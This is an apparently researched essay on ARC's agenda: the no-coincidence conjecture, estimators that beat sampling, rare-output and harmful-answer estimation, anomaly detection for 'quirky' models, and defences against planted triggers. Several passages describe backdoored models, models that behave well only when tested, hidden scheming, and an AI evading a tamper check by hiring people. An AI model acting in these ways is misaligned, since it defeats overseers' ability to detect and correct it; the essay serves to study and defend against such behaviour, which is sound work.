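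Because of this freedom, V might accept a circuit with an untouched block and a trigger if an attacker submitted one. The conjecture guarantees nothing about circuits that someone chose. Acceptance means only that the lack of a trigger would not be an outrageous coincidence.

### Versions that failed and a version with a proof

ARC first tried circuits that read n bits and return one, with "always returns 1" as the surprising property. But many deep random circuits return the same answer on every input, so always returning 1 is not surprising. Even if random circuits behaved like random functions, V could ignore the advice and check whether the circuit returns 1 on 20 pseudorandom inputs, a test that a typical random function would pass only about one time in a million.

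The next version used circuits that take 2n bits as input and return n bits, and the property was that the circuit never returns all zeros. A few tests can no longer show whether a circuit has the property, because even a circuit that sometimes returns all zeros does so too rarely for a few tests to catch. But random circuits of this kind still did not behave like random functions, so ARC switched to reversible circuits.

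Before working on circuits, ARC had proved a version about counting triangles. It concerns random graphs with three groups of n points, where each pair of points from different groups is joined with a probability of about 1/√n. With n = 10,000 and a probability of 1/100, the expected number of triangles is a million, with a standard deviation of about 2,000. A graph counts as an outrageous coincidence if it has more than about n^1.75 triangles, which is ten million here. For large n, a linear-time verifier can recognise every such graph if given the right advice, and for almost all random graphs no advice makes it accept. The time limit matters because a polynomial-time verifier could simply count the triangles.

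A short derivation suggests what the advice could be. For each pair of groups, take the links to be a table of 0s and 1s, with the average density subtracted from each entry. By a standard inequality, the number of surplus triangles is at most the factor by which one table can stretch a list of numbers, multiplied by the overall sizes of the other two tables. In a random graph, the stretching factor grows like n^0.25. If there are far more than n^1.75 triangles, either the graph has too many links, which V can count, or some table stretches a particular list by much more than n^0.25. The advice is that list, which V can check by going through the links once. Other researchers extended the theorem to polygons with more sides and to the permanent, a relative of the determinant that is #P-hard to compute. ARC decided that none of these settings was rich enough to test the idea properly.

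### Can the verifier be made stricter?

The 99% in the conjecture is somewhat arbitrary. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an extra assumption, a verifier that wrongly accepts 1% of random circuits without property P can be turned into one that wrongly accepts far fewer.

The argument starts with the circuits that V wrongly accepts. A trigger and the advice that V accepted together prove such a mistake, so deciding whether V wrongly accepts a given circuit is an NP problem. Deciding whether a circuit has a trigger is NP-complete, so a fast translation can turn any circuit C into another circuit f(C) that has a trigger exactly when V wrongly accepts C. The new verifier requires acceptable advice for both C and f(C). If C has property P, then V's acceptance of C is not a mistake, so f(C) also has property P, and good advice exists for both. If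 V wrongly accepts C, then f(C) has a trigger, and the new verifier still rejects C if V rejects f(C).

The extra assumption, "Reduction-Regularity", is that some suitable translation gives V a second attempt that removes at least a fixed fraction δ of its remaining mistakes in each round. After m rounds, the error rate is at most 1% × (1 − δ)ᵐ. If δ is 0.1, 44 rounds bring it below one in 10,000. But if each translation squares the size of the circuit, 44 rounds also multiply the exponent in the running time by 2⁴⁴. The running time is still polynomial for a fixed number of rounds, but it is too long for any computer.

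If the error rate could be reduced to zero with reasonable resources, NP would equal coNP. The argument's author thought the amplified version made the conjecture somewhat more doubtful, and was inclined to think the conjecture false. Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that the amplified version also seemed plausible, given how fast its resource requirements grow, and that a proof of it without the extra assumption would not much reduce his confidence in the conjecture. He saw no particular reason for Reduction-Regularity to hold. Another ARC researcher pointed out that the danger would arise if the verifier's resource requirements grew only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the error rate. Because there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, one could then make ε too small for even a single mistake. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which seemed unlikely to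 have such an easy proof.

### From circuits to neural networks

One proposed version concerns transformers. Take a process that generates text with some pattern, and let the surprising property be that a transformer predicts this text well on average. V should accept every transformer with the property, given suitable advice, and reject 99% of random ones. This version seems to have the same flaw as ARC's first attempt with circuits, because V could work without the advice. It could run the transformer on a fixed set of pseudorandomly chosen texts and accept if the transformer predicted them much better than random transformers do. The proposer argued that a few tests could not replace the advice because they cannot disprove a claim about an average, but a few thousand tests usually estimate an average well. A property such as "never makes one particular rare mistake" would be harder to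 check by sampling.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, chose a property of that kind, namely that a randomly initialised network never gives an all-negative output on a certain set of inputs. If the output consists of 20 independent numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, about one input in a million should give an all-negative output. Finding no such input in a set of a trillion would be as surprising as property P is for a reversible circuit.

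This works only if the network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson show that, for very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, independence depends on the activation function, the rule that each unit applies to its total input. The function must be nonlinear, and its average over a standard bell curve must be zero. Tanh meets both conditions, but the widely used ReLU does not, because it is never negative and so its average is above zero. If two inputs start out unrelated, the correlation between their signals in a ReLU network is about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it approaches 1 as more layers are added. Subtracting about 0.4 from the ReLU's output makes its average zero, and small correlations then shrink by about a quarter at each layer.

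The result makes these networks good candidates for the conjecture but proves nothing about advice. It also relies on an approximation that ignores small effects of finite width, and for most activation functions the width must grow exponentially with the depth. A single exceptional circuit at each of infinitely many sizes would be enough to refute the conjecture, and training might never produce anything like it. Dunbar and Aaronson therefore seem to go too far when they suggest that, if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect them inside AI models.

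### What would settle it

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof, an unconditional refutation, or a refutation that assumes only standard cryptography. An unconditional refutation would show that NP differs from coNP, and therefore that P differs from NP, which is a major open problem. It would also have to show indirectly that every verifier misses some circuit, because if it gave an explicit family of circuits and one proof that they all have property P, that proof could serve as the verifier's advice.

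ARC suspects that even if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove it, since they probably cannot rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. Researchers could then hope, at most, to find a specific verifier that seems to work. ARC has looked at small reversible circuits with the property and found an obvious reason in each case, but this is weak evidence about large ones. Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One objection is that some mathematical facts have no short explanation. ARC accepts this for unsurprising facts, such as a particular program stopping after exactly 100 steps, but not for coincidences too improbable to expect in any circuit.

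ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023, but by November 2025 it had reorganised its research around estimators that match or beat random sampling. The no-coincidence idea still has a role, because ARC expects a structural reason whenever a trained network behaves very differently from an estimate that is accurate for random networks. But its researchers do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding such a reason and using it in an estimator. The June 2026 overview says that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag".

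*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling. The squared error after t random samples is proportional to 1/t, so its running total grows without limit, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The researchers conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep its running total finite. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version in which programs consult a random oracle, and the researchers verified it with the proof checker Lean. The main conjecture, about ordinary computation, is very likely false as well.

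The counterexample does not affect the weaker claim that mechanistic estimators can match sampling, and it does not address the no-coincidence conjecture. Hilton and colleagues consider it weak evidence against ARC's deeper conjectures. But it removes one way to avoid defining "mechanistic". If estimators had always been able to beat sampling, AI systems could have searched for ones that did, without anyone defining the term.

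### Advice that exists and advice that someone can find

If the no-coincidence conjecture is true, advice exists, but it doesn't follow that anyone can find it. The five worlds differ mainly in whether anyone can find it. If P equals NP, the conjecture is true and V needs no advice, because it can decide property P by itself. In the other four worlds, the conjecture could be true or false, as far as anyone knows.

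If it is true, then finding advice for a given circuit is an NP search problem, because V can quickly check any proposed advice. A short derivation then extends the earlier conclusions about triggers to advice. In Heuristica, a checker can usually find advice for circuits from a known, efficient process. In Pessiland, this is guaranteed only if the process produces the advice along with the circuit. In Minicrypt and Cryptomania, it is not guaranteed even then, because a builder who knows the advice may be able to keep it secret.

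Obfuscation is the clearest example of how good advice can exist but be hard to find. Suppose someone obfuscates a circuit that has property P for an obvious reason, and the result is also a reversible circuit. An outsider may see no reason for the new circuit to have P. But the original circuit, the reason and the obfuscator's random bits make good advice, because V can rerun the obfuscator and check that it produces the same circuit. Such circuits therefore don't contradict the conjecture, but a checker who never receives the random bits may be unable to use the conjecture. ARC hopes to get around this by collecting the advice while a model is being trained.

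Even a proof of the conjecture, with a practical way to find advice, would not provide a runtime detector, because property P concerns a whole circuit and a runtime detector has to judge a single input. ARC hopes that full explanations of a model's behaviour would make anomaly detection possible, but nobody has derived that from the conjecture.

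## What can already be estimated for typical networks?

The task in ARC's recent work is to predict a network's average output from its weights. Anyone can score a prediction today by comparing its error with that of random sampling. The theorems so far hold in all five worlds but cover only networks with random weights. For trained networks there are experiments, mostly on small models.

### Matching random sampling

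If a tester runs a network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. The "matching sampling principle", as ARC stated it in 2025, is the conjecture that every network architecture has an estimator whose squared error is no larger than this, even for the worst choice of weights. The estimator receives the weights and an explanation not much longer than the weights, and it has about as much time as N runs of the network would take.

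The estimator must also be "mechanistic", an informal requirement that ARC illustrates with an example. Suppose a rough calculation from the weights predicts an average output of 0, but running the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs gives 1 every time. A sampler would estimate an average near 1. A mechanistic estimator would raise its estimate only to 100/2ⁿ, because nothing it has calculated gives a reason to expect 1 on the other inputs. Good behaviour whenever someone tests a model would therefore mislead a sampler about the model's other behaviour, but not this estimator.

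The principle as stated so far has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting each input into two parts, c and x, and requiring the estimator to find the average over x for a randomly chosen c. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ such averages, far too many for the explanation to contain.

Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate its failure rate. Suppose the catastrophe detector C raises the alarm only when three conditions all hold, each true for one input in a million. If we can tell from the weights that the conditions are independent, the failure rate is one in 10¹⁸. Measuring the three rates separately takes roughly three million samples, while measuring the failure rate directly would take about 10¹⁸. Some networks have no such structure, so ARC asks only that an estimate match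 the performance of sampling in general.

### An estimator for random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete result so far. It estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron with independent random weights when the inputs are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

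The estimator starts with a description of the whole input distribution and calculates how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. The description is a list of cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

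1. At the input, every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. Each unit in the next layer adds up its inputs, multiplied by its weights. A standard formula gives the cumulants of these totals.
3. Each unit then applies its activation function. The estimator approximates this function with polynomials, computes the new cumulants up to some order K, and mostly ignores the rest.
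4. After the last layer, the estimator reports the mean.

In the first layer, the calculation is exact. If the squares of the weights into a ReLU unit add up to 2, the unit's total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.41, and its average output is about 0.56. In later layers, the totals follow a bell curve only approximately. The approximation is close in a wide network because each total combines many weakly related units, and the higher cumulants provide small corrections.

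For a network of width n, the squared error is proportional to 1/nᴷ, so tracking one more order of cumulants reduces it by about a factor of n but requires a larger table. At width 256, the third-order table has about 17 million entries and the fourth-order table about 4 billion. Wu and colleagues found a compressed form of these tables that cuts the running time by a factor of n.

Two theorems cover networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. The basic estimator reaches a mean squared error of ε² in time proportional to n²/ε², which matches sampling up to a constant factor. The compressed version takes time proportional to n/ε², provided that ε² is at most about 1/n². For example, with a width of 1,000 and a target mean squared error of one in a million, sampling needs about a million runs with a million multiplications per layer, or 10¹² multiplications per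 layer in total. The compressed estimator needs about 10⁹, ignoring constant factors.

Those constants grow with depth, so Wu and colleagues also measured performance on ReLU networks of width 256. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the compressed estimator's squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4, though the theory predicts that it would regain its advantage in a wider network. Counting operations also makes the estimator look faster than it is, because the current code spends most of its running time on small steps that add little to the count.

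The estimator did especially well on rare events. In one test, the researchers replaced the last activation function with a threshold, so the average output became the probability of exceeding 3. They gave the estimator about as much computation as 5,695 random samples require. With that much computation, random sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. The estimator's relative error stayed under 30% for events 100 times rarer (about one in 570,000), and it outperformed every other method tested down to probabilities of about one in 50 million.

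### What an average over weights guarantees

The estimator uses one network's weights to predict that network's average output, but the theorems bound its squared error only on average over random draws of the weights. At most 1% of random networks can therefore have a squared error more than 100 times the average, and the user gets no warning when a network is one of them. In this respect, the estimator resembles an error-prone heuristic in Heuristica.

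Estimation for typical networks is easy on average, and this doesn't depend on any conjecture. It would hold even in Cryptomania, because independent random weights would almost never form a password check. The new method saves a factor of n, but it doesn't make a hard problem easy, because sampling already estimates an ordinary average in polynomial time in every world. ARC reports that related methods match sampling when estimating how often random logical formulas are true. Exact counting for such formulas remains #P-complete in the worst case.

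An attacker who chooses the weights can choose one of the exceptions. Training also produces weights that are far from independent. Wu and colleagues used the estimator to train a small "student" network to imitate a random "teacher" network. The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so they could adjust the student to lower the estimated error without drawing any samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the guarantee weakens as the student's weights stop being random.

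ARC has also studied networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first layer of weights is random and training sets the second. It does not expect cumulant tracking to work there, because the high-order cumulants that the method drops may be the largest. Instead, it plans to collect other summary numbers during training and supply them as advice. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on this case but no full solution.

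### Rare outputs of small transformers

Researchers have tested other estimators on trained networks, though no theorems guarantee their accuracy. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Python code or Spanish word fragments, and estimated how often a particular token (a word or piece of a word) would be the model's top prediction for what came next. They chose target tokens whose probabilities, measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use roughly 65,536 runs, too few for most targets to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

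Two of the methods use importance sampling. They look for inputs that make the target more likely, sample mostly from those, and give each hit less weight to correct for the bias. One method adjusts each position in the input separately, while the other takes a random walk through whole inputs.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the top score. The second, inspired by ARC's ideas about independence, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the fraction of these artificial activations that would produce the target.

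The table shows average loss (lower is better). An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The constant guess represents ordinary sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell-curve fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, by position | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
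| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size, and only the random-walk version did not get worse as the models grew. This was a disappointing start for ARC's approach. Even with more samples, the recombination method's losses levelled off above those of importance sampling, because the two parts of an activation are not really independent.

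Wu and Hilton still prefer to work on activation-based methods, because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, so it fails when the output requires a hidden password. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard hash function. Treating its outputs as random gives a sensible probability estimate of one in 2²⁵⁶ for any chosen output, without finding an input that produces it.

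That estimate is limited too, because a buyer cannot use it to tell whether a model is the dangerous or the harmless password model described earlier. It gives 2⁻²⁵⁶ for both, which is right on average over all possible stored strings.

### What has improved since 2024

Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces this loss with one that stays finite at zero. On the same benchmark, Parulekar and Liu found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

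A newly proposed method works on activations. It starts with a population of typical activations, discards those furthest from producing the target token, copies the survivors and moves the copies at random. It then repeats these steps with a stricter cutoff. If half the population survives each of 20 rounds, the estimated probability is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more, recombination did better than the new method, because recombination's estimates tend to be too high. A safety tester might reasonably prefer that bias. Parulekar and Liu warn that some activations their method visits may not correspond to any real text, and they have not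 tested it on models of modern size. Even the benchmark's "true" values are rough for the rarest tokens, because a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

Larger models have been easier to study when the prompt is fixed and the answer is random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available chat models. Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters) gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of requests produced at least one harmful answer.

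A more efficient method samples from an unsafe version of each model, made by shifting its internal activations away from refusal, and then reweights the results. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each occurrence counts as a hundredth. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

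The method depends on an automated judge, which serves as C, to recognise harmful answers. It estimates the risk for a known prompt and does not search for triggers. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence about another.

### Testing mechanistic anomaly detection

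Runtime detection has had mixed results in experiments. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt named a character like "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it named one like "Bob". The detector had to notice when the model was using the faulty rule, which sometimes gives the right answer anyway.

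The researchers fitted their detectors only to easy questions with four Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with 24 new names, half of them Bob-like. Most detectors measured how unusual the model's activations were compared with those on the easy questions. Others estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer, which is closer to the idea of a mechanism.

The score is the probability that a detector rates a random Bob-like example as more anomalous than a random Alice-like one, so guessing gives 0.5. On Mistral, the best activation-based and contribution-based detectors both averaged 0.85 across the tasks. On Llama, they averaged 0.76 and 0.73, respectively. A simple alternative, checking how easily a reworded prompt changed Mistral's answer, scored 0.51.

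The averages conceal large differences between tasks. In the table, "average" is the mean score across detectors, and "best" is the highest score any detector reached.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

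Llama had learned both ways of answering on the last two tasks, so there was a difference to detect. The population task was unusually demanding because the correct answer was almost always "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones. The "best" columns are optimistic because choosing the best detector for a task requires labelled anomalies, which nobody has for a natural trigger.

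Even a score of 0.85 is far too low for a safeguard. If normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that score and a 1% false-alarm rate catches only about a fifth of anomalies. Some of the success may come from recognising names. In an earlier version of the test that used only the names Alice and Bob, detection was easier on almost every task. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may help where the stakes are low, but that no detector worked across all models and tasks.

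### Matolcsi's objections

Dávid Matolcsi worked at ARC for a little over a year and explained his scepticism in a sequence of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. One of them, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, begins with a special case that removes the philosophical difficulty. Suppose a slow model T is trustworthy, and a developer trains a faster model U to give the same answers. An anomaly is then any input on which they disagree. The detector must spot these inputs about as fast as U runs, so it cannot just run T.

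ARC's rough idea was to match parts of U's computation with parts of T's. Matolcsi doubts this can work and gives chess as an example. T might search through every possible line of play, while U is a neural network that has learned to pick good moves. They often choose the same move, but U need not contain anything resembling T's search. If the models can also search the web or consult people, an explanation of why they agree must include facts about the world, which nobody can derive from the weights.

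ARC's 2026 overview partly answers the last point. An estimator may learn about the outside world from samples, such as how many users want help with homework, as long as it analyses the model mechanistically. ARC's reason is that training has shaped the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but has not shaped the outside world. ARC had spent very little time on the details, and its answer does not cover the chess example.

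Matolcsi also expects the false alarms that worry ARC to be common. In one example, a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots, and the AI builds its own swarm to save the diamond. Others at ARC accepted that a detector would probably flag a case this strange, but they disagreed with Matolcsi about less unusual cases. Matolcsi thought even an unfamiliar drill might set off the alarm.

As a remedy, ARC proposed the fragility test, which deletes some of the AI's actions and checks whether the cameras start to disagree. Matolcsi points out that an AI could hire people to do the tampering. Deleting the instruction to hire them would remove all the tampering at once, so the cameras would still agree.

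Matolcsi's broadest complaint was that nobody could say what a detection algorithm would look like. The posts came out before most of ARC's work on matching sampling, which has since produced specific algorithms with measurable errors. These algorithms estimate averages and do not detect anomalies, so the complaint still stands for runtime detection.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) argues that the programme is worth pursuing even though it may fail. It depends on two assumptions. The first is the no-coincidence idea, that surprising patterns have explanations, which Christiano considers very likely to hold for all computations. The second is that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they discovered by hand, but Christiano thinks this second assumption is less likely than not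 to hold. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

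## Does it help to see how the model was made, or to repair it unseen?

In the theorem against runtime detection, the defender has only the finished program. A developer who trained a model also has the data, the random seed and perhaps many intermediate versions of the weights. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this extra information might be enough to detect a trigger even in an obfuscated model, and they call for variants of their game in which the defender learns more about how the function was built.

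In the paper's own hard case, a defender can detect the trigger by knowing just a little about how the model was made. The attacker builds both the original function and the altered one from a secret key. A defender who has the key can compute the original function's answer on the suspect input and compare it with the answer of the function they received. If the two answers differ, the input is the trigger.

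Knowing how a model was made can also make certification possible when checking the finished model is not enough. In the earlier example, the model misbehaves when the hash of its input matches a stored 256-bit string, and no efficient checker can tell whether a matching 128-bit password exists. But if the trainer published the rest of the model first and then took the string from a public lottery that nobody could rig, a buyer would know that the string is random and so, as before, almost certainly has no password.

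In Pessiland, a training record adds little, because a checker can use an inverter to find a substitute for the seed. Minicrypt and Cryptomania have one-way functions, which rule out such an inverter, so in those worlds the record may contain information that nobody can recover from the weights.

### What a rerun can check

Kaneko lists four ways an attacker can get a secret rule for recognising triggers into a model: the labels of the training data, training inputs designed around the secret, the random choices made during training, and direct edits to the weights. Labels alone cannot install a rule that is too hard for a defender to relearn. The known cryptographic constructions use the random choices or the weights instead.

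A developer can guard against both by taking the seed from a public lottery and running the training program twice. If the run is exactly repeatable and both runs produce the same weights, nobody edited the weights afterwards. This check takes as much computation as training, and it doesn't cover the training data. Kaneko's theorem doesn't apply to inputs designed around a secret. The record contains these inputs, but nothing marks them as suspicious.

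Rerunning training doesn't help with natural triggers either. In Christiano and colleagues' construction, the key lets the defender recompute a well-behaved original. Ordinary training has no such original, and repeating it exactly produces the same model with the same triggers. The training record would have to help in some other way, such as by making the model easier to explain.

### Explaining a model while it learns

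The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argued in 2022 that because a model's weights determine what it does, it should be possible to explain any behaviour without mentioning training. The difficulty is finding the explanation. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC proposed searching for it in parallel with training, so that nobody has to recover it from the finished weights. ARC does not need people to understand the explanation, because only an algorithm has to read it.

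A simple kind of training illustrates the argument that this search could keep pace. Suppose each step tries 1,000 small random changes to the model and keeps the best one. Choosing one change out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information. Suppose also that the explanation was good before the step, and that a change of about 10 bits makes it good again. Another 1,000 trials should then find that change. Over a million steps, finding the explanation takes about a billion trials, the same number as training the model. Someone who searched blindly from the finished weights would have to choose among 2^10,000,000 possible explanations.

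Real training uses gradient descent, which calculates a good direction for each change instead of trying changes at random. ARC thinks the argument probably extends to gradient descent if it works for random changes. The argument also requires a formal score for explanations that takes about as much computation as the model's own score, and no such score exists yet.

An explanation can also be more complicated than the model, as in the Game of Life. One of ARC's toy problems has two sensors on a grid, and the second often detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first. This happens because of gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid. Gliders aren't part of the game's rules, so small changes to an explanation of the rules might never lead to them. But gliders can only cause a noticeable correlation if they often arise by chance among the random cells the model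 simulates, so a search that uses as much computation on random cells as the model does should find them too.

The argument fails when a step uses information that isn't available to the search. An attacker who knows a 128-bit password can write its hash into the model in one step. Random changes would almost never produce that hash, and a search for the matching explanation might need around 2¹²⁸ trials. Explaining a model during training is therefore more promising for natural triggers than for planted ones.

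Even for natural triggers, a small improvement to a model might require a large change to its explanation. ARC had neither a strong argument that the search always keeps pace nor a clear counterexample. That the search keeps pace is essentially the second assumption in *Returning to ARC*, which Christiano thinks is less likely than not to hold.

### What should the search explain?

Dávid Matolcsi raises more practical problems in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next word in ordinary text, so the search for an explanation must begin during that stage, before anyone has trained the model to guard a diamond or do any other particular job. The explanation of why the model predicts text well must be general enough to adapt later to whatever behaviour matters. If a company builds its new model on an old one, the early part of training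 is already over, and Matolcsi thought ARC might have to ask the company to start from scratch.

The search also has limited compute, which ARC hopes can be a small percentage of the compute used for training. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory, but one that accepts too many facts unexplained might also accept "the model behaves well when asked to", which could hide deception. Scheming may do nothing for a model's performance, and Matolcsi saw no way to make a search reliably explain it while ignoring the countless other details that don't affect performance.

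ARC said in a 2026 reply that its plan no longer requires this choice. The explanation given to its estimators should now cover all the structure the network learned, so that a single explanation helps answer any typical question about the network. A very specific question might need extra advice, roughly as long as the question. The explanation would not need to include unstructured details, because the estimator could handle them by computing for longer.

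The new plan also distinguishes more firmly between facts to explain and facts to accept. Facts that follow from computation alone, such as how much less likely a chess program is to beat a given opponent after losing its queen, need an explanation. Facts about the outside world can come from data, and the search would be biased toward simple ones, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The fact that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search should look for simpler facts that imply it.

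This answers Matolcsi's objection only if ARC can explain everything a network learns, which is a more ambitious goal than it had before. ARC still has to decide which facts about the outside world to include.

### Repairing answers without finding the fault

A user might be able to repair a model without understanding it or finding its triggers, just as people wash their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. Some functions allow this through random self-reducibility, an idea from the 1980s. To answer one question, the user asks random questions instead and combines the answers.

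Suppose the correct function h(x) is the remainder when 7x is divided by 101. A model f computes it correctly on every input from 0 to 100 except 20, where an attacker has made it return 0 instead of 39. To find h(20), the user picks a random r, runs the model on 20 + r and on r, and subtracts the second result from the first. If r is 50, then f(70) = 86 and f(50) = 47, and the difference is 39, the correct answer.

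This works because h(x + r) − h(r) = h(x) for every r. The two questions are related, but each is uniformly random on its own, so if f is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, the difference is wrong with probability at most 2ε, or about 2% here. If the user repeats this 21 times and takes the most common answer, the chance of error is below one in ten trillion. The attacker may know the method and choose x, but cannot predict r.

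*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to several kinds of function. Its methods never read the model's code, so obfuscation does not affect them. The proofs hold whichever of the five worlds is real. The paper also reverses part of ARC's attacker-defender game by letting the attacker choose the trigger but not the true function or the distribution of inputs.

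Under their definition, a repair succeeds if the repaired answers are accurate on average and nearly the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the user started with. Some answers can still be wrong, but an attacker who chose the model would have almost no influence over any particular answer.

### Which functions can be repaired?

The first method replaces a whole model whose inputs are random bit strings. It requires the true function to be close to a weighted sum of parities in which every nonzero weight has size at least τ. A parity is +1 if the number of 1s among some chosen bits is even, and −1 if it is odd.

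1. The user measures the suspect model's average squared error on labelled examples. It must be at most τ²/36, and the true function must be equally close to the weighted sum. Each parity's weight in the model is then within τ/3 of its weight in that sum.
2. Parities that belong in the sum therefore have weights of size at least 2τ/3 in the model, and all others have at most τ/3. An algorithm that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published in 1989 finds the large ones by querying the model.
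3. The user discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from fresh labelled examples. The model has contributed only a list of parities, and any sufficiently accurate model would have given the same list.

This covers decision trees on n input bits with depth at most log n, which is about 10 when n is 1,000. The known method for learning such functions from random examples takes around n^(log n) steps, or about 10³⁰ for 1,000 bits, while the repair takes polynomial time. But the guarantee holds only if the suspect model is wrong on at most about one input in 36 million.

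The other methods repair one answer at a time, for functions of n real numbers. Adding a random r no longer works, because x + r may fall outside the range of allowed inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two points on a straight line through x, each uniformly random on its own. If the true function is linear, its values at these points determine its value at x. The user repeats this several times and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't depend on n. The method also needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about n.

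However, the method can amplify small errors. In a 100-dimensional ball, about 87% of random points lie in the outermost 2% of the radius, so the two points are usually far from a trigger near the centre and relatively close to each other. If they are 98 and 99 units from x and the model's answer at each is off by 0.01, the estimate at x can be off by nearly 2. In general, an estimate accurate to within δ requires a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs. For polynomials of degree d, the method uses d + 1 points on the line, and errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ.

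The basic linear method leaves a margin of error, within which the attacker controls the answer. Suppose a tax office audits every return with a fraud score above 0.5, and repaired scores are accurate to within 0.1. An attacker could help a return with a true score of 0.55 avoid an audit. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version of the method uses fresh examples to remove any consistent bias, though the attacker can still make the answers more variable.

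### Why this does not repair a language model

The user can test the suspect model's accuracy, but generally has to assume that the true function has the right form. Nobody has shown that the correct answers to ordinary prompts have that form. For example, a user cannot add a random prompt to a medical question, give the model the sum and subtract the random part from the answer.

A function has no structure to exploit if the correct answer to each input is an independent coin flip, because the other answers give no information about it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that repairing a model of such a function is essentially no easier than learning the function from scratch, for any method that only queries the model. They also cite a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman, which implies that such queries give no general advantage over random examples if the inputs can follow any distribution. This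 is why their methods assume that inputs are uniformly random over a known set.

Another approach, randomised smoothing, runs the model on many small variations of an input and combines the answers. It can help when a model is wrong only at isolated points, but an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on every input near the trigger without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy. Self-reduction avoids this because its random questions range over the whole set of inputs.

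Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether wider classes of functions that are common in real data allow similar repairs and whether reading the model's weights would help.

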